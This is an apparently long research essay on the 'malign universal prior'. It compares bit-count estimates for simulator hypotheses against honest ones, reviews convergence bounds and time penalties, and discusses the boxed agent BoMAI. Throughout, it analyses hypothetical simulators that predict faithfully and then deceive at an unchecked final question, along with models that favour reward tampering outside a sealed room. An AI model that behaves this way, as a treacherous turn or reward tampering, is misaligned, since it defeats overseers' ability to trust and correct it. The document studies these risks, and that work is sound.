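The rule itself could take even less. LifeWiki's *Conway's Game of Life* gives it as B3/S23, which lists the neighbor counts for birth and for survival. A rule of this type takes 18 bits, one yes or no for each of nine possible neighbor counts, for both live and dead cells. But those bits specify the rule only in a language that already has a grid and a way to count neighbors. A task on code.golf is to read a 32 × 32 grid and print its next state, and *Game of Life in GolfScript in Bytes* lists one golfer's best program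 at 71 bytes. Some of those bytes handle input and output, but the total is still 536 bits more than Xu's figure. That difference is larger than the 337 bits needed for the coarse address of one person in our universe.

Xu chooses the shortest version because simulators can concentrate on people whose universal machine describes the simulators' universe briefly. That is sensible for simulators, but a definition of a person uses one particular machine, so we need the length of the shortest description on that machine of any universe with suitable inhabitants. We don't know that length, and the 4 bytes for the Game of Life stand in for it. Tromp (2026), in *The Largest Number Representable in 64 Bits*, calls it cheating to design a language for the result one wants, and thinks people can only recognize such cheating afterward, not define it formally.

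The 8 bytes for the starting pattern give one bit to each cell of an 8 × 8 box. Xu chose that size knowing that the smallest pattern that grows forever has 10 cells, and that a 12-cell pattern copies itself in HighLife, a variant of the game. Neither fact is much evidence about intelligent life, and nobody knows whether any of the 1.8 × 10^19 patterns that fit in the box would lead to it. If none would, a short formula could generate a starting pattern that covers a much larger area. Tromp's *Binary Lambda Calculus* describes a tiny programming language he designed for measuring description lengths. A 167-bit program in it prints an endless string with a 1 at every prime-numbered position. If a formula for the starting pattern were about that long, Xu's total would rise from 112 bits to about 215.

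Two bytes for sampling is too low, at least for a Turing machine. The rule has to read the cell at very long intervals, so that life has time to evolve before the output gets far. Xu suggests using a busy beaver number, which is the largest number of steps that a machine with n states can take before it stops, if it starts on a blank tape with two symbols. In Tromp's encoding, such a machine takes

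n × 2 × (2 + ⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉) bits

where the brackets mean rounding up. Sixteen bits therefore buy a machine with two states, which stops after at most 6 steps. Four states take 40 bits and give 107 steps, and five take 50 bits and give about 47 million. With six states, at 60 bits, the number is too large to write out in ordinary digits. Lambda calculus does better, since a 49-bit program in it produces a number above Graham's number, a famous giant from a mathematical proof. Six to eight bytes would therefore be a safer allowance than two, provided that somebody could still control the cell after so long a wait.

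### Why a megabyte of data is not a megabyte of description

Xu then estimates that a user of the universal prior will have fed it "at least a megabyte of raw information", or about 8 million bits, by the time of an important decision. The data must imply that someone is using the prior to make an important decision, and which universal machine they chose. He infers that every program that still fits the data will be at least a million bytes long. Specifying simulators takes 10 to 1,000 of those bytes, which leaves nearly all of them for specifying that the simulators want to influence this particular decision.

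The inference fails because a long string can have a short program. Tromp gives a 55-bit program that prints a string of 65,536 bits, all ones. The common compression program gzip compresses the same string to 344 bits. How much shorter the shortest program is than the data depends on the regularities in the data.

Xu concedes "some cart-horse issues" here but doesn't say what they are. One is circularity. The simulators have a million bytes to spare only if no rival program explains the data in far fewer, and the count was supposed to determine whether one can. On Hutter's rough figures, the laws of our physics and a coarse address take as few as 16,337 bits. Noise in the recording may well add millions of bits, but it adds them to every program, so it doesn't give the simulators any bytes to spare.

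Xu's estimate still seems to favor the simulators when compared with 16,337 bits, because even the top of his range is only half that. But it describes one universe with one history, and doesn't explain why its inhabitants would choose us. A reviewer commenting below *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* compares the problem to counting pigeons and holes. The reviewer asks how many universes of simulators fit into programs below a certain length, how many users of the prior fit into programs below another, and whether anyone can attempt a numerical estimate of either.

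There are fewer than 2^128 programs shorter than 128 bits, and a program without random input prints only one string, so it takes at least a million different programs to write out the data of a million different people. The starting pattern might provide the variety. If 2^24 of the patterns in the box led to civilizations, and each civilization chose a different target, they could cover about 17 million people without any more bits. If only one pattern led to life, the program would need extra bits to choose among targets.

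### Cohen's count in bits

Cohen published his estimates in his 2021 discussion with Christiano. Each is a point estimate with a range:

| Part | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Simulators emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not yet begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They make good guesses about the output channel | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
| They decide to write the targeted strings | 15 | 8–35 |
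| They decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96, later 81 | 47–277, later 44–187 |
| A program that searches for important decisions directly | 30 | 18–100 |

Each total is the sum of the individual estimates, and its range runs from the sum of their low ends to the sum of their high ends. With the first estimates, the direct search is 66 bits shorter than the program with simulators, so the odds in its favor are about 7.4 × 10^19 to 1. Cohen lowered the figure for the channel after Christiano pointed out that a program could search for a suitable channel instead of describing one. That reduces the gap to 51 bits and the odds to 2.3 × 10^15 to 1.

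Unlike Cohen, Xu thinks the simulators are a serious threat, but he allows more bits for producing them and giving them a channel. He allows 112 bits, whereas Cohen's first three entries, which cover the same steps, added up to 76 bits at first and 61 later. Christiano allowed even fewer. In 2016 he thought that, once we know the prior is doing something interesting, the simulators' share of it could plausibly exceed one in a million or one in a billion, which corresponds to 20 to 30 bits.

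Each of Cohen's ranges is a 50% interval for the estimate he would reach after an hour of thinking and writing by himself, so it describes how much he might change his mind, not how far he might be from the truth. He also doesn't know how many bits the most basic programs take, such as one that prints only zeros, but he adds this unknown number to both the entry for the emergence of simulators and the direct search, so it cancels when we compare them.

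The ranges for the two totals overlap. The simulators might take as few as 44 bits and the direct search as many as 100, in which case the simulators would take 56 fewer. But Cohen says the ranges are fairly correlated, and if every entry moved up or down together, the direct search would still take fewer bits. At the bottom of the later ranges it takes 18 bits and the simulators take 44, and at the top it takes 100 and they take 187. The simulators take fewer bits only if they are easy to specify and a direct search is hard.

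No calculation supports any of the entries, though we can test a few of them. Christiano's guess that a Turing machine with two to four states could contain life corresponds to 16 to 40 bits in Tromp's encoding, which agrees well with Cohen's 18. But mathematicians have determined the busy beaver numbers for machines with up to five states, and to do that they had to find out which of those machines ever stop. They would probably have failed if one of the machines had a civilization on its tape. Some six-state machines raise very hard mathematical problems, so 60 bits may be a more realistic minimum for this kind of machine. Cohen's machines have more tapes and a supply of random bits, and might need fewer states.

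The estimate of 18 bits for output that has not yet begun also looks low if the program has to specify a late starting time, which took about 50 bits in the examples above. The program might need fewer bits if it waited for a special pattern instead.

### What the 30 bits describe

The competing program in Cohen's table is the simulator-free direct search from his cancellation argument, not the physics-level hypothesis with an address in coordinates. The table omits the bits needed to pick out one target because both programs need the same number.

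By Cohen's figures, the simulators need fewer bits than an address in coordinates. Suppose they choose among a million equally important targets, which takes 20 bits. Their total is then 101 bits on his later estimates, while the coarse address takes 337 bits before counting the laws of physics. The simulators therefore lead by 236 bits, or odds of about 1.1 × 10^71 to 1. Even if every entry were at the top of its original range, they would still lead by 40 bits. The table therefore supports the intended explanation only if some program can find important decisions in far fewer bits than an address takes.

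The entry for the direct search is therefore the only one in the table that could reverse the result by itself. If guessing the channel took no bits, the simulators would still need 56 bits against 30. If the direct search took 100 bits, which is within Cohen's range, the simulators would lead by 4 bits on his first estimates and by 19 on his later ones.

Cohen admits he doesn't know how to write the direct search, but he presumes it is short because the idea behind it is fairly simple. However, the program needs an interpreter, as Christiano had pointed out, and Tromp's universal machine for binary lambda calculus takes 232 bits when written in that language. Basic programs in the language are much shorter, so Cohen's unknown constant can't explain most of the difference. *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* adds that such a search needs computable weights and a way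 to continue when some of the programs it tries never finish. A direct search has to include all this, whereas simulators can work it out for themselves. The direct search also needs a test for important decisions.

If we put 232 bits in the table and allow 49 bits for a late start, Cohen's later estimates leave the simulators ahead as long as a universe with life takes fewer than 138 bits in the same language. Tromp's program for the primes is longer than that, and nobody has written a program for a universe with life in lambda calculus, so even this version doesn't settle the question.

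The choice of machine could easily reverse it again. In Python, the "exec" command already serves as an interpreter and takes only 32 bits to spell. In a language like this, the direct search needs very few bits for most of its machinery. It would still need to recognize an important decision in a universe made of particles or cells, and neither Python nor lambda calculus has a command for that.

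### Christiano's criticism of the table

Christiano applied his beacon argument to the table. Since the direct search may scan many worlds, he would let the simulators' program scan many too. He would replace the first three entries with a single scan for some pattern that simulators could build.

Cohen accepted that the change would save a lot of bits, which fits his preliminary guess that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits.

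If the scan is the shorter of the two, as Christiano expected, it takes 15 to 22 bits instead of Cohen's 30. The two decisions, to write the strings and to mislead, add another 20:

| Version of the count | Simulators | Direct search | Which is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's first estimates | 96 | 30 | direct search, by 66 bits |
| Cohen's later estimate for the channel | 81 | 30 | direct search, by 51 bits |
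| Scan for patterns replaces the first three entries | 35–42 | 30 | direct search, by 5–12 bits |
| Scan also covers the decision to write | 20–27 | 30 | simulators, by 3–10 bits |

Christiano argued for the last version too. If the scan looks for something that hardly ever exists unless simulators make it on purpose, finding it implies that they decided to write, so most of the 15 bits for that decision are no longer needed. The odds then change from 32–4,096 to 1 against the simulators to 8–1,024 to 1 in their favor.

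Christiano also questioned the two entries for decisions, which total 20 bits. That means only about one civilization in a million tries to influence the prior to mislead its users, which he found surprisingly low, though not totally indefensible. Cohen separated the two decisions because he thinks most civilizations that write the data would do so to survive, believing that somebody will stop simulating them at the first wrong bit. His 5 bits for the decision to mislead mean that 31 out of 32 would have this motive and would never mislead anyone on purpose. If one civilization in a thousand tried to mislead, the two decisions would take 10 bits instead of 20, which alone could cancel most of the direct search's remaining lead.

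All these figures are for a camera or some other stream of data. To define a person, the direct search also needs instructions for getting from the stored record to the human. Cohen's 51-bit lead equals about six characters of ordinary code, and a lead of 5 to 12 bits equals one or two. The extra instructions would almost certainly be longer than that. If the person has to answer new questions, the simulators' program also needs an input channel, which would add about 25 bits if it takes as many as Cohen later estimated for an output channel. The direct search would need its own instructions for putting the questions to the person, and neither Xu nor Cohen estimated their length.

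## Would more data about the person settle the matter?

All these counts compare programs that fit the person's record. A longer record excludes more programs, so enough data might exclude the simulators too, whatever their lead in bits. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues along these lines in his review of Xu's post. In any world that a program could generate, prediction with the universal prior is mathematically guaranteed to do as well as the best program for that world once it has enough data. Simulators can therefore keep their weight only by predicting correctly, and if they always do that, they aren't influencing anything.

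*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* had accepted the weaker point that simulators can't predict well in every possible world, but replied that they can ignore the worlds that don't interest them. Wentworth's guarantee rules out this reply because it applies to each computable world separately. He concludes that the problem must go away if we supply enough data before asking for any output, although nobody can calculate how much is enough.

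### A limit on the total error

Suppose a predictor gave the next bit a probability of q before it arrived. Its log loss for that bit is −log₂ q, which is zero if q was 1, one bit if q was 1/2, and ten bits if q was 1/1,024. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so the losses add up:

total loss over x = −log₂ M(x)

Now suppose that a program of K bits prints the true sequence. It fits however much of the sequence has arrived, so it always contributes 2^(−K) to M(x). M(x) can never fall below that amount, and therefore

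total loss ≤ K bits

*On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* (Hutter, 2006) gives essentially this derivation in one line. The limit is the same whether the sequence has a million bits or never ends. If a 100,000-bit program generated a billion-bit recording, the predictor would lose at most 0.0001 bits per bit of data on average.

The limit also applies to the number of wrong guesses. Hutter (2003), in *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, considers a predictor that always predicts the more probable symbol. When it is wrong, it has given the right symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to its total loss. It can therefore make at most K wrong guesses, however long the sequence is.

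A real recording contains unpredictable noise, so a predictor's total loss grows without limit as the recording gets longer. But if a program of K bits gives the true probabilities, the universal prior gives every string at least 2^(−K) times its true probability. A predictor using that prior therefore loses at most K bits more than one that knew the true probabilities from the start.

### What one false prediction costs

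Suppose there are only two programs, a true one of 1,000 bits and a simulator of 600 bits. As long as both fit the data, the odds favor the simulator by 2^400 to 1. New data that both programs predict correctly don't change the odds, so they are the same after a trillion bits of data as after a thousand. The predictor is right throughout, even though it assigns nearly all the probability to the wrong program.

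Then the simulators write a 0 where the real next bit is a 1. The predictor gave the 1 a probability of about 2^(−400), so it loses about 400 bits. The simulators' program no longer fits the data, and the true program now dominates the predictions. The limit for a 1,000-bit program allows at most two errors of this size, since three would add up to 1,200 bits. Even two would require another simulator program of about 200 bits, because each such error divides the total weight of the remaining programs by 2^400. The 200-bit program would cause the first error and the 600-bit program the second.

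When all other programs are included, one false bit does less damage to the predictor, but the simulators can survive it. In *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, Hutter (2007) proves that any symbol, right or wrong, always keeps a small share of the probability. He takes the programs that fit the data so far and adds an instruction to print a chosen symbol at position n. Apart from a constant, this instruction takes K(n) bits, the length of the shortest program that outputs n. For an arbitrary position around the billionth bit, that is perhaps 40 bits.

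Someone could patch the simulators' program in the same way, so that it prints the correct 1 where they wrote a 0. The patched program would be about 640 bits long, still 360 bits shorter than the true one, and it would contain the same simulators. If the simulators went back to writing true data, they could mislead the predictor about ten times before the patches made their program as long as the true one.

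The simulators could also choose at random whether to mislead the predictor in each run. If they mislead it in 1,023 runs out of 1,024, the accurate runs keep 1/1,024 of the simulators' weight, a loss of ten bits. They could do this about 40 times, and each time the predictor would be about 99.9% confident of something false. However the simulators divide their influence, the 400-bit lead limits the total, so a forecaster who could survive all these errors would eventually be safe from them.

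### Why the limit doesn't protect the definition of a person

The limit applies to the predictor's total error, not to when the errors occur. Simulators can wait as long as they like before making a wrong prediction, because correct predictions don't reduce their lead. Hutter writes in the 2007 paper that limits on total error suit a setting where each outcome follows its prediction, but after a fixed number of observations "they give no guarantee on the next instance."

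He also derived a limit for single predictions. Ignoring constant factors, the probability that the predictor gives to a wrong bit at position n lies between two values:

2^(−K(n)) ≤ probability of the wrong bit ≤ 2^(2K − K(n))

For an endless string of 1s, K is tiny and the two values are nearly equal, so the predictor soon becomes confident of another 1. For a true program of 1,000 bits, the upper value stays above 1 until K(n) exceeds 2,000 bits, and a probability limit above 1 rules nothing out. A number n must have nearly 600 digits to be that complex, so the record would have to be almost 10^600 bits long before this formula ruled anything out. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) describes the guarantee for complex strings as very weak.

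In Christiano's 2012 proposal, the question comes after the record has ended, and nobody ever checks the answer. The simulators can therefore replace the answer without losing weight, and they need to do so only once. A proof that at most two large errors can occur gives little protection, because the first one fixes the AI's goal.

A commenter replied to Wentworth that if some important decisions never receive feedback, simulators can predict correctly on everything else and mislead only on those decisions. The commenter agreed that the simulators wouldn't matter if every important decision received feedback and people had time to recover from a catastrophe.

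Wentworth liked this way of putting it, but he thinks feedback matters mainly as information. If we can tell which answers are correct for a certain kind of question, we can put many such questions and their answers into the data beforehand, and the data will rule out simulators who answer them falsely. This fails if we can't tell which answers are correct and the simulators can recognize the questions. Another reply added that knowing the correct answers isn't enough if the data don't include the relevant questions, because the first failure might be fatal.

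The question in Christiano's proposal meets both of Wentworth's conditions for failure. Christiano proposes asking the virtual human what is valuable because nobody knows the answer, so the record can't contain it. Simulators can recognize the question because it follows the end of the record and comes with enormous computing resources for the person. Experimenters could add ten thousand more questions to the record, even ones about ethics, and simulators could copy every recorded answer faithfully and still answer the last question however they liked.

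### What a richer record can rule out

More data would still exclude many bad explanations. A program that stores the data verbatim soon becomes longer than its rivals. Approximate models of the person also do worse as the data grows. Suppose a rough psychological model gives each bit of a brain recording a probability 0.1% lower than the physics-level hypothesis does. Over a billion bits, this adds up to a disadvantage of about 1.4 million bits, many times the length of Hutter's longer program for all of physics. Detailed data would also exclude simulators who can reproduce human history only roughly.

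A longer recording doesn't put simulators at a disadvantage if they can copy it exactly, because their program doesn't get longer. Extra detail can even increase their advantage, since a record that seems more informative to a scientist may be harder to read out of a simulation of physics. Suppose a brain recording comes from 1,000 arbitrarily numbered electrodes. A rule that reads the brain directly needs about 8,529 bits to specify which of the 1,000! possible orders the signals go in, while simulators would copy the finished file. The experimenters could avoid most of those bits by numbering the electrodes in a regular pattern, and a physics-level hypothesis might save some by following the wires.

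There is one way in which an informative record helps. Hutter's 2007 paper gives a limit on the errors still to come after n observations, which depends on

K(true program, given the record) + K(n)

The first term is the number of extra bits needed to specify the true program to someone who already has the record. Hutter gives the example of a stream of identical pictures, each of which takes a million bits to describe. The limit on total error allows almost a million errors. But someone who has seen one picture needs only the instruction to repeat it, so the limit on future errors allows just a few.

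This is because any program that prints the record can be extended to stop after n bits, work out the true program from the data and run it from there. Even the simulators' program has honest extensions of this kind, in which the simulators write the record but the extension replaces them before they can answer the question. An honest extension makes the program longer by no more than the code it adds, so a record that keeps this code short limits how much shorter the simulators' program can be than the shortest honest one.

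For a brain scan, the extension would be an emulator, a set of rules for reading the scan and running the brain forward. If the simulators lead the physics-level hypothesis by 400 bits, an emulator helps only if it takes fewer than 400 bits. Specifying where the record ends might take 40, which leaves 360 bits, or 45 characters, for the rules. A 10,000-bit emulator would make no difference here. It would help if the simulators led by 20,000 bits, as they might if their universe were much simpler than ours, because it would cut their lead roughly in half.

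The simulators would still get more weight under the prior, because an extension is always longer than the program it extends. Anyone who could write the emulator would also already have the scientific model of a brain that the definition by simplicity was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Does a program need extra bits to mislead?

*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* considers an objection that would favor honest programs however much data there is. The objection is that a program that predicts the first N bits correctly and then starts to mislead must contain the switch, so it must be longer than a program that only predicts correctly. The post replies that the simulators decide when to mislead, so their program doesn't need to contain the switch.

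When simulators are involved, a program may need extra instructions to prevent the switch. In the previous example, the honest extension is longer than the original program because it has to take control away from the simulators at the right moment.

Another weakness of the objection is that it compares a misleading program with an honest version of itself. In the worked example, the honest rival is a different program that is 400 bits longer. Even if the simulators' program needed an explicit switch, naming an arbitrary moment around the billionth bit would add only about 40 bits, so the program would still be about 360 bits shorter than its rival.

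A round number would add far fewer bits. Hutter points out that the universal prior therefore gives more probability to a surprise on day 2^20 than on a comparable day with no short description. He calls such dates magic numbers and doesn't find the effect completely absurd, since people did expect software failures on 1 January 2000. The end of a record might be such a moment if the experimenters chose a round length.

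### Worlds that react to the predictor

Wentworth names an exception to the guarantee, which covers only sequences that a program could generate. No program can compute the universal prior, so a world that contains a second user of the prior, or that reacts to the predictor's output, may fall outside the guarantee. For example, someone could copy the predictor, see which bit it assigns the higher probability, and always produce the other one. The predictor would then be wrong every time, which is worse than guessing by coin flip. This doesn't contradict the limit of K bits, because no program can generate the sequence, so K is infinite.

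Less contrived cases have the same structure. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a form of the universal prior to choose actions that earn rewards, and its actions change the data it later receives. A published forecast can likewise bring about the event it predicts. Wentworth infers that the simulators' influence depends on both the universal prior and the surroundings in which it is used. He expects this influence to disappear once researchers have a better theory of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about.

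Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove that prediction can fail in a very simple world of this type. They study a variant of AIXI that uses the universal prior to predict a single sequence of its own alternating actions and observations. Each observation repeats the action before it, so the sequence might begin 00 11 11 00 11. Yet for some sequences of actions, the probability that the prior gives to the correct observation never settles at 1. No program can generate these actions, so the guarantee does not apply to the combined sequence, even though the observations follow a trivial rule.

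Rescaling the probabilities so that they always add up to 1 fixes the failure in deterministic worlds, but whether it works in worlds with chance events is an open problem. Wyeth and Hutter also let an adversary choose the actions, and they don't know whether their agent would ever choose such actions itself. They recommend reflective oracles, because an agent with such an oracle is no harder to compute than the worlds it considers. A commenter on Wentworth's review doubted that this would remove the simulators. An agent with a reflective oracle seems to face the same problem, and so does someone in a computable universe who only estimates the universal prior by mathematical reasoning.

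The exception matters most for an AI that keeps acting and learning. A person's record is a finite string, which some program can always print, and a definition that caps program length and running time is computable. The guarantee can therefore hold in full for the record without applying to the answer, because no further data arrive to test the answer. This is a problem for Wentworth's hope that simulators matter only where the universal prior was already known to fail, because they could control the definition of a person even in a world where nothing reacts to the predictor.

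## Can a different measure of simplicity or a different specification change the result?

More data cannot remove an advantage that simulators have in program length, so a fix must change how we measure length or what the programs have to describe. Anyone who defines a person by simplicity can choose the machine, penalize running time, or find another way to point to the data. Each change can shift the totals by hundreds or thousands of bits, but it can often shorten the simulators' programs too.

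### Choosing the language

Changing the machine changes every description length by at most a constant, but the designer can choose which programs get shorter. Suppose we build a simulation of our universe into the machine and let programs call it by starting with a 1. Every other program starts with a 0, which makes it one bit longer. On Hutter's rough figures, the physics-level hypothesis becomes 16,000 to 160,000 bits shorter. Hypotheses about simulators in another universe don't get shorter, so they lose most or all of any advantage they had from shorter laws. To build such a machine, we would need to know the exact laws and starting conditions of our universe, which nobody does.

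Simulators in our own future would save as many bits as the physics-level hypothesis, because they live under the same laws. In Christiano's invented example, where the physics-level read-out rule takes 1,000 bits and the simulators' rule takes 600, the simulators would still be ahead by 400 bits.

Requiring 100,000 zeros in front of any program that doesn't use our physics would not exclude other universes, because the read-out rule is itself a program. It could ignore the built-in simulation and run the laws of another universe instead, much as "exec" lets a python^10 program escape the rules of python^10. If those laws take 284 bits, running them this way might take a few dozen more, however many zeros we require elsewhere. To prevent this, we would have to write read-out rules in a language too weak to simulate anything. The intended rule would then have to follow a moving person and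 decode their signals in that language, which could make it much longer. Even then, people in our future could build an object that a weak rule can read.

It is harder to choose a language that shortens the description of the person than one that shortens the physics. Putting the origin of the coordinates in the laboratory would save up to 337 bits, the length of the coarse address, but nobody can calculate where the laboratory would lie in a simulation that starts at the big bang. A built-in test for keyboards would shorten the instructions for finding a typist, but simulators could respond by building keyboards. A command that reproduced only this person would need a working model of their brain.

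The choice of machine also affects whether simulators try to write our data. As Xu pointed out, they prefer targets whose machine gives the simulators' own universe a short description. If our machine needed thousands more bits to describe their universe than ours, they could expect almost no influence here and would have little reason to try.

Pruss (2026), in *Algorithmic priors and human nature*, asks which language a reasonable person should use. The ideal language would have words for nature's real divisions, but finding those divisions is one of the main purposes of science. If rationality required us to start with that language, we would have to finish much of the inquiry before beginning it. The existing language of science is also a risky choice, because a revolutionary theory may be clumsy to state in it but simple in a new vocabulary. Pruss therefore proposes a language that suits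 human beings as communicators. He expects it to lead to the truth because human nature may require us to trust it to some extent, and because that trust is justified if a good God who loves the truth created us.

Pruss writes about rational belief and doesn't discuss simulators. His proposal would rule out the most blatant rigging, but its effect on the bit counts is unclear. A language made for people would have short expressions for "person" and "decision", which would help both the physics-level hypothesis and Cohen's direct search for important decisions. It would also have a short expression for "message", which would help simulators. Human words are short partly because listeners already know what they mean. A machine that used them would need an exact test for each one in terms of particles, and nobody has written such tests.

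### Charging for running time

The universal prior ignores running time, which lets simulators wait for life to evolve and then simulate whole universes. A common alternative, which goes back to the computer scientist Leonid Levin, adds a charge for time:

charged length = length of the program + log₂(number of steps it runs)

Doubling the running time therefore counts the same as adding one bit to the program. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe can have performed at most about 10^120 elementary operations since the big bang. If simulating it takes that many steps, the running time adds 399 bits.

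Suppose the laws take 16,000 bits on both sides, the read-out rules come from Christiano's example, and the simulators need 10^18 times as many steps as a direct simulation of our universe. For comparison, a direct brain model with one bit for each of the 10^14 connections would take about 2.5 × 10^24 steps to run if each connection handles ten signals per second for 80 years.

| Program | Length in bits | Steps | Charge | Charged length |
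|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics-level hypothesis | 17,000 | 10^120 | 399 | 17,399 |
| Simulators | 16,600 | 10^138 | 458 | 17,058 |
| Direct brain model | 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 81 | about 10^14 |

The simulators' lead falls from 400 bits to about 340, before we subtract the bits needed for targeting. To lose all 400 bits, they would have to be 2.6 × 10^120 times slower than the physics-level hypothesis. Their lead would grow if their universe could evolve life and reproduce the record in 10^90 steps, perhaps by simulating only the part of our history that affects the record. Their running-time penalty would then be 100 bits lower than that of the physics-level hypothesis.

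The brain model's penalty is 318 bits smaller than the physics-level hypothesis's, but that difference is negligible beside the length of the model. Under a logarithmic penalty, the brain model would beat its rivals only if somebody could compress it to within a few hundred bits of their length.

The penalty for running time does exclude one kind of simulator, a tiny universe that needs an enormous time to produce anyone. An output channel that starts at step 10^1,000 takes only a few characters to specify, but the penalty for running that long adds 3,322 bits. Waiting for a number of steps set by a six-state busy beaver number would add far more bits than any program could save, so life would have to evolve early.

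But Lloyd's figure counts quantum operations, and the best general methods for simulating quantum systems on an ordinary computer take exponentially many steps. An exact description of 1,000 interacting two-state particles may need 2^1,000 numbers, and handling them would add about 1,000 bits to the time penalty. For a whole universe, the penalty in bits could exceed the number of atoms. On an ordinary machine, the physics-level hypothesis would then get less weight than any hypothesis in which simulators live under easily computed laws and have found a good approximation of ours. A definition that penalizes running time should therefore use a quantum machine.

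A steeper penalty for running time would change which program is favored. Suppose the measure adds a fixed number of bits, c, for each step a program runs, instead of for each doubling of the number of steps. A simulation of our universe then takes 10^120 × c bits, which is too many unless c is extremely small. The brain model takes 10^14 + 2.5 × 10^24 × c bits. Its total must also be lower than that of a program that quotes the record, so the record must be longer than 10^14 bits. With a record of 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes, the brain model has the lowest total of the three if c is between about 10^(−106) and 3.6 × 10^(−10) bits per step. If c is larger, the program with the lowest total quotes the record and contains no person.

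A penalty in this range rules out programs that evolve life inside a whole universe. But a program could still contain a small artificial mind that needs no universe around it. The mind might be given the same list of connections and work out how a brain uses them. If a general reasoner like this takes fewer bits to specify than the rules of neuroscience, its program is shorter than the brain model, and the reasoner can choose the answer to the last question.

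Another option is to limit running time and compare only the lengths of programs that stay within the limit. A limit of 10^121 steps would admit the physics-level hypothesis in the table and exclude the simulators, but it would also admit faster simulators. A limit of 10^30 would exclude every program that simulates a universe exactly. In his 2011 essay *Hazards for formal specifications*, Christiano considered changes to the measure of complexity and more specific models of computation. He thought that these might solve individual problems but that the problems did not look readily solvable in general.

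### Cohen's agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) tried to design a safe AI with the help of a time penalty. Their agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who types in its rewards. Its work is divided into episodes, and opening the door ends the current episode. BoMAI tries to maximize only the reward for the current episode. Nothing it causes outside the room can affect that reward, so it should have no use for power over the outside world.

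The agent has to learn from experience what its reward is, and two models can fit that experience equally well. In one, the reward is the number that the operator enters. In the other, it is the number that the computer's memory will hold a year later. The models agree as long as nobody tampers with the memory, but an agent that planned with the second model would want someone outside to do so. As with simulators, no past data can distinguish the two models, so which one the agent favors depends on the prior.

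In the May 2019 version, Cohen and colleagues reduce a model's weight for each state of its Turing machine and multiply that weight by β^ℓ, where ℓ is the number of steps the model may use per episode and β is a number between 0 and 1. They also require the operator, in randomly chosen episodes, to take an amnesia-causing drug before leaving the room. A model that looks a year ahead must predict whether the operator will take the drug, because it affects what the operator does outside. Each wrong prediction wastes computation, so the memory model needs a higher ℓ and gets less weight.

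The prior in an earlier draft had a loophole because it penalized models for the time they took to run but not for the time needed to work out their descriptions. Cohen had posted the draft on a forum with cash prizes for good comments, and Christiano won $90 for explaining the consequences (Cohen 2019, *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*). Suppose an accurate simulation takes 10^15 steps per episode and β is 0.999. The penalty is then about 1.4 × 10^12 bits. A program only a few bits longer could avoid most of this penalty by calculating the predictions for the first N episodes in advance and storing them in a table. The prior would begin to penalize slow models as intended only when N was too large to specify in about 10^12 bits, which is far beyond any possible number of episodes. Cohen conceded the point and based the next version on the number of states.

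### Wei Dai's comment

The largest prize, $120, went to Wei Dai for a comment about simulators. Dai noted that an ordinary machine might need exponential time to simulate quantum physics exactly. The model with the most weight might then be an alien superintelligence that runs quickly on such a machine. The superintelligence would predict the operator accurately until it chose to make the agent output something harmful.

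Cohen answered that such an alien must use some method of prediction, and a program that ran the method directly would be faster than one that ran the alien as well. Dai replied that the program with the alien could be shorter, because describing a fast and accurate method for predicting a human might take far more bits than describing a mind with a reason to invent the method. He compared this to a robot stranded on a planet without technology. The shortest program that gets the robot to another star probably contains a general intelligence that can invent what it needs, rather than a list of all the inventions.

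Whether the alien wins depends on β. If its program is b bits shorter but takes Δ more steps per episode, it has more weight whenever

b > Δ × log₂(1/β)

If Δ is 10^15, the alien would have to save 1.4 trillion bits when β is 0.999, but only 1.4 bits when β is 1 − 10^(−15). We can't simply choose the lower β, because an accurate model of the world is also slow. If it takes 10^15 more steps than a crude model, then at that β its predictions have to be 1.4 trillion bits better before it overtakes the crude one. Dai argued that if β is close enough to 1 for the agent to learn physics in a reasonable time, the alien's slowness is almost irrelevant.

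Christiano supported Dai with his own count, which won another $35. Suppose a program needs n bits to state the laws of physics and N bits to directly state a fast approximation of their consequences, where N is much larger than n. Simulators can start from the n-bit laws and derive the approximation by reasoning.

Cohen thought that a program that only does science must be shorter than one that does science and later misleads. Christiano asked for a concrete example of a scientific procedure that no agent with goals could match in both length and speed. Cohen had no example to give, but he pointed out that many of humanity's most useful algorithms have short descriptions, and he expected that a powerful search method would too. Like the similar argument about direct searches for important decisions, this one depends on comparing two programs that nobody has written.

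They also disagreed about how slow the simulators would be. Cohen was 97% confident that running a method inside a simulated world takes at least twice as long as running it directly, and 75% confident that evolved life would make the program extremely slow. One reply was that the program could let the inhabitants write functions for the machine to run at full speed. Dai doubted that every machine would allow this, but thought that building the innermost part of one loop into the program would recover most of the lost time. Cohen objected that every such addition makes the program longer.

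BoMAI plans with the single most probable model instead of a weighted average of all models, which gives it a protection that a full universal prior lacks. Cohen thought that simulators with a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total weight could take over a world that relied on the average, but that in his design they would need the most probable model, and different groups could not add their weights together. Someone defining a person could likewise use only the shortest program. That would help if the simulators had many programs that were each longer than the right one, but not if one of their programs was the shortest.

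*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) replaces the penalty for time with a penalty for memory. Its machines have unlimited memory between episodes and limited memory during each one, and a model loses weight for every cell of the limited memory it uses. A model of the room alone should need fewer of these cells than a model that also follows events outside, so the operator no longer needs the amnesia drug. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability approaches 1 that the agent eventually uses only models that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

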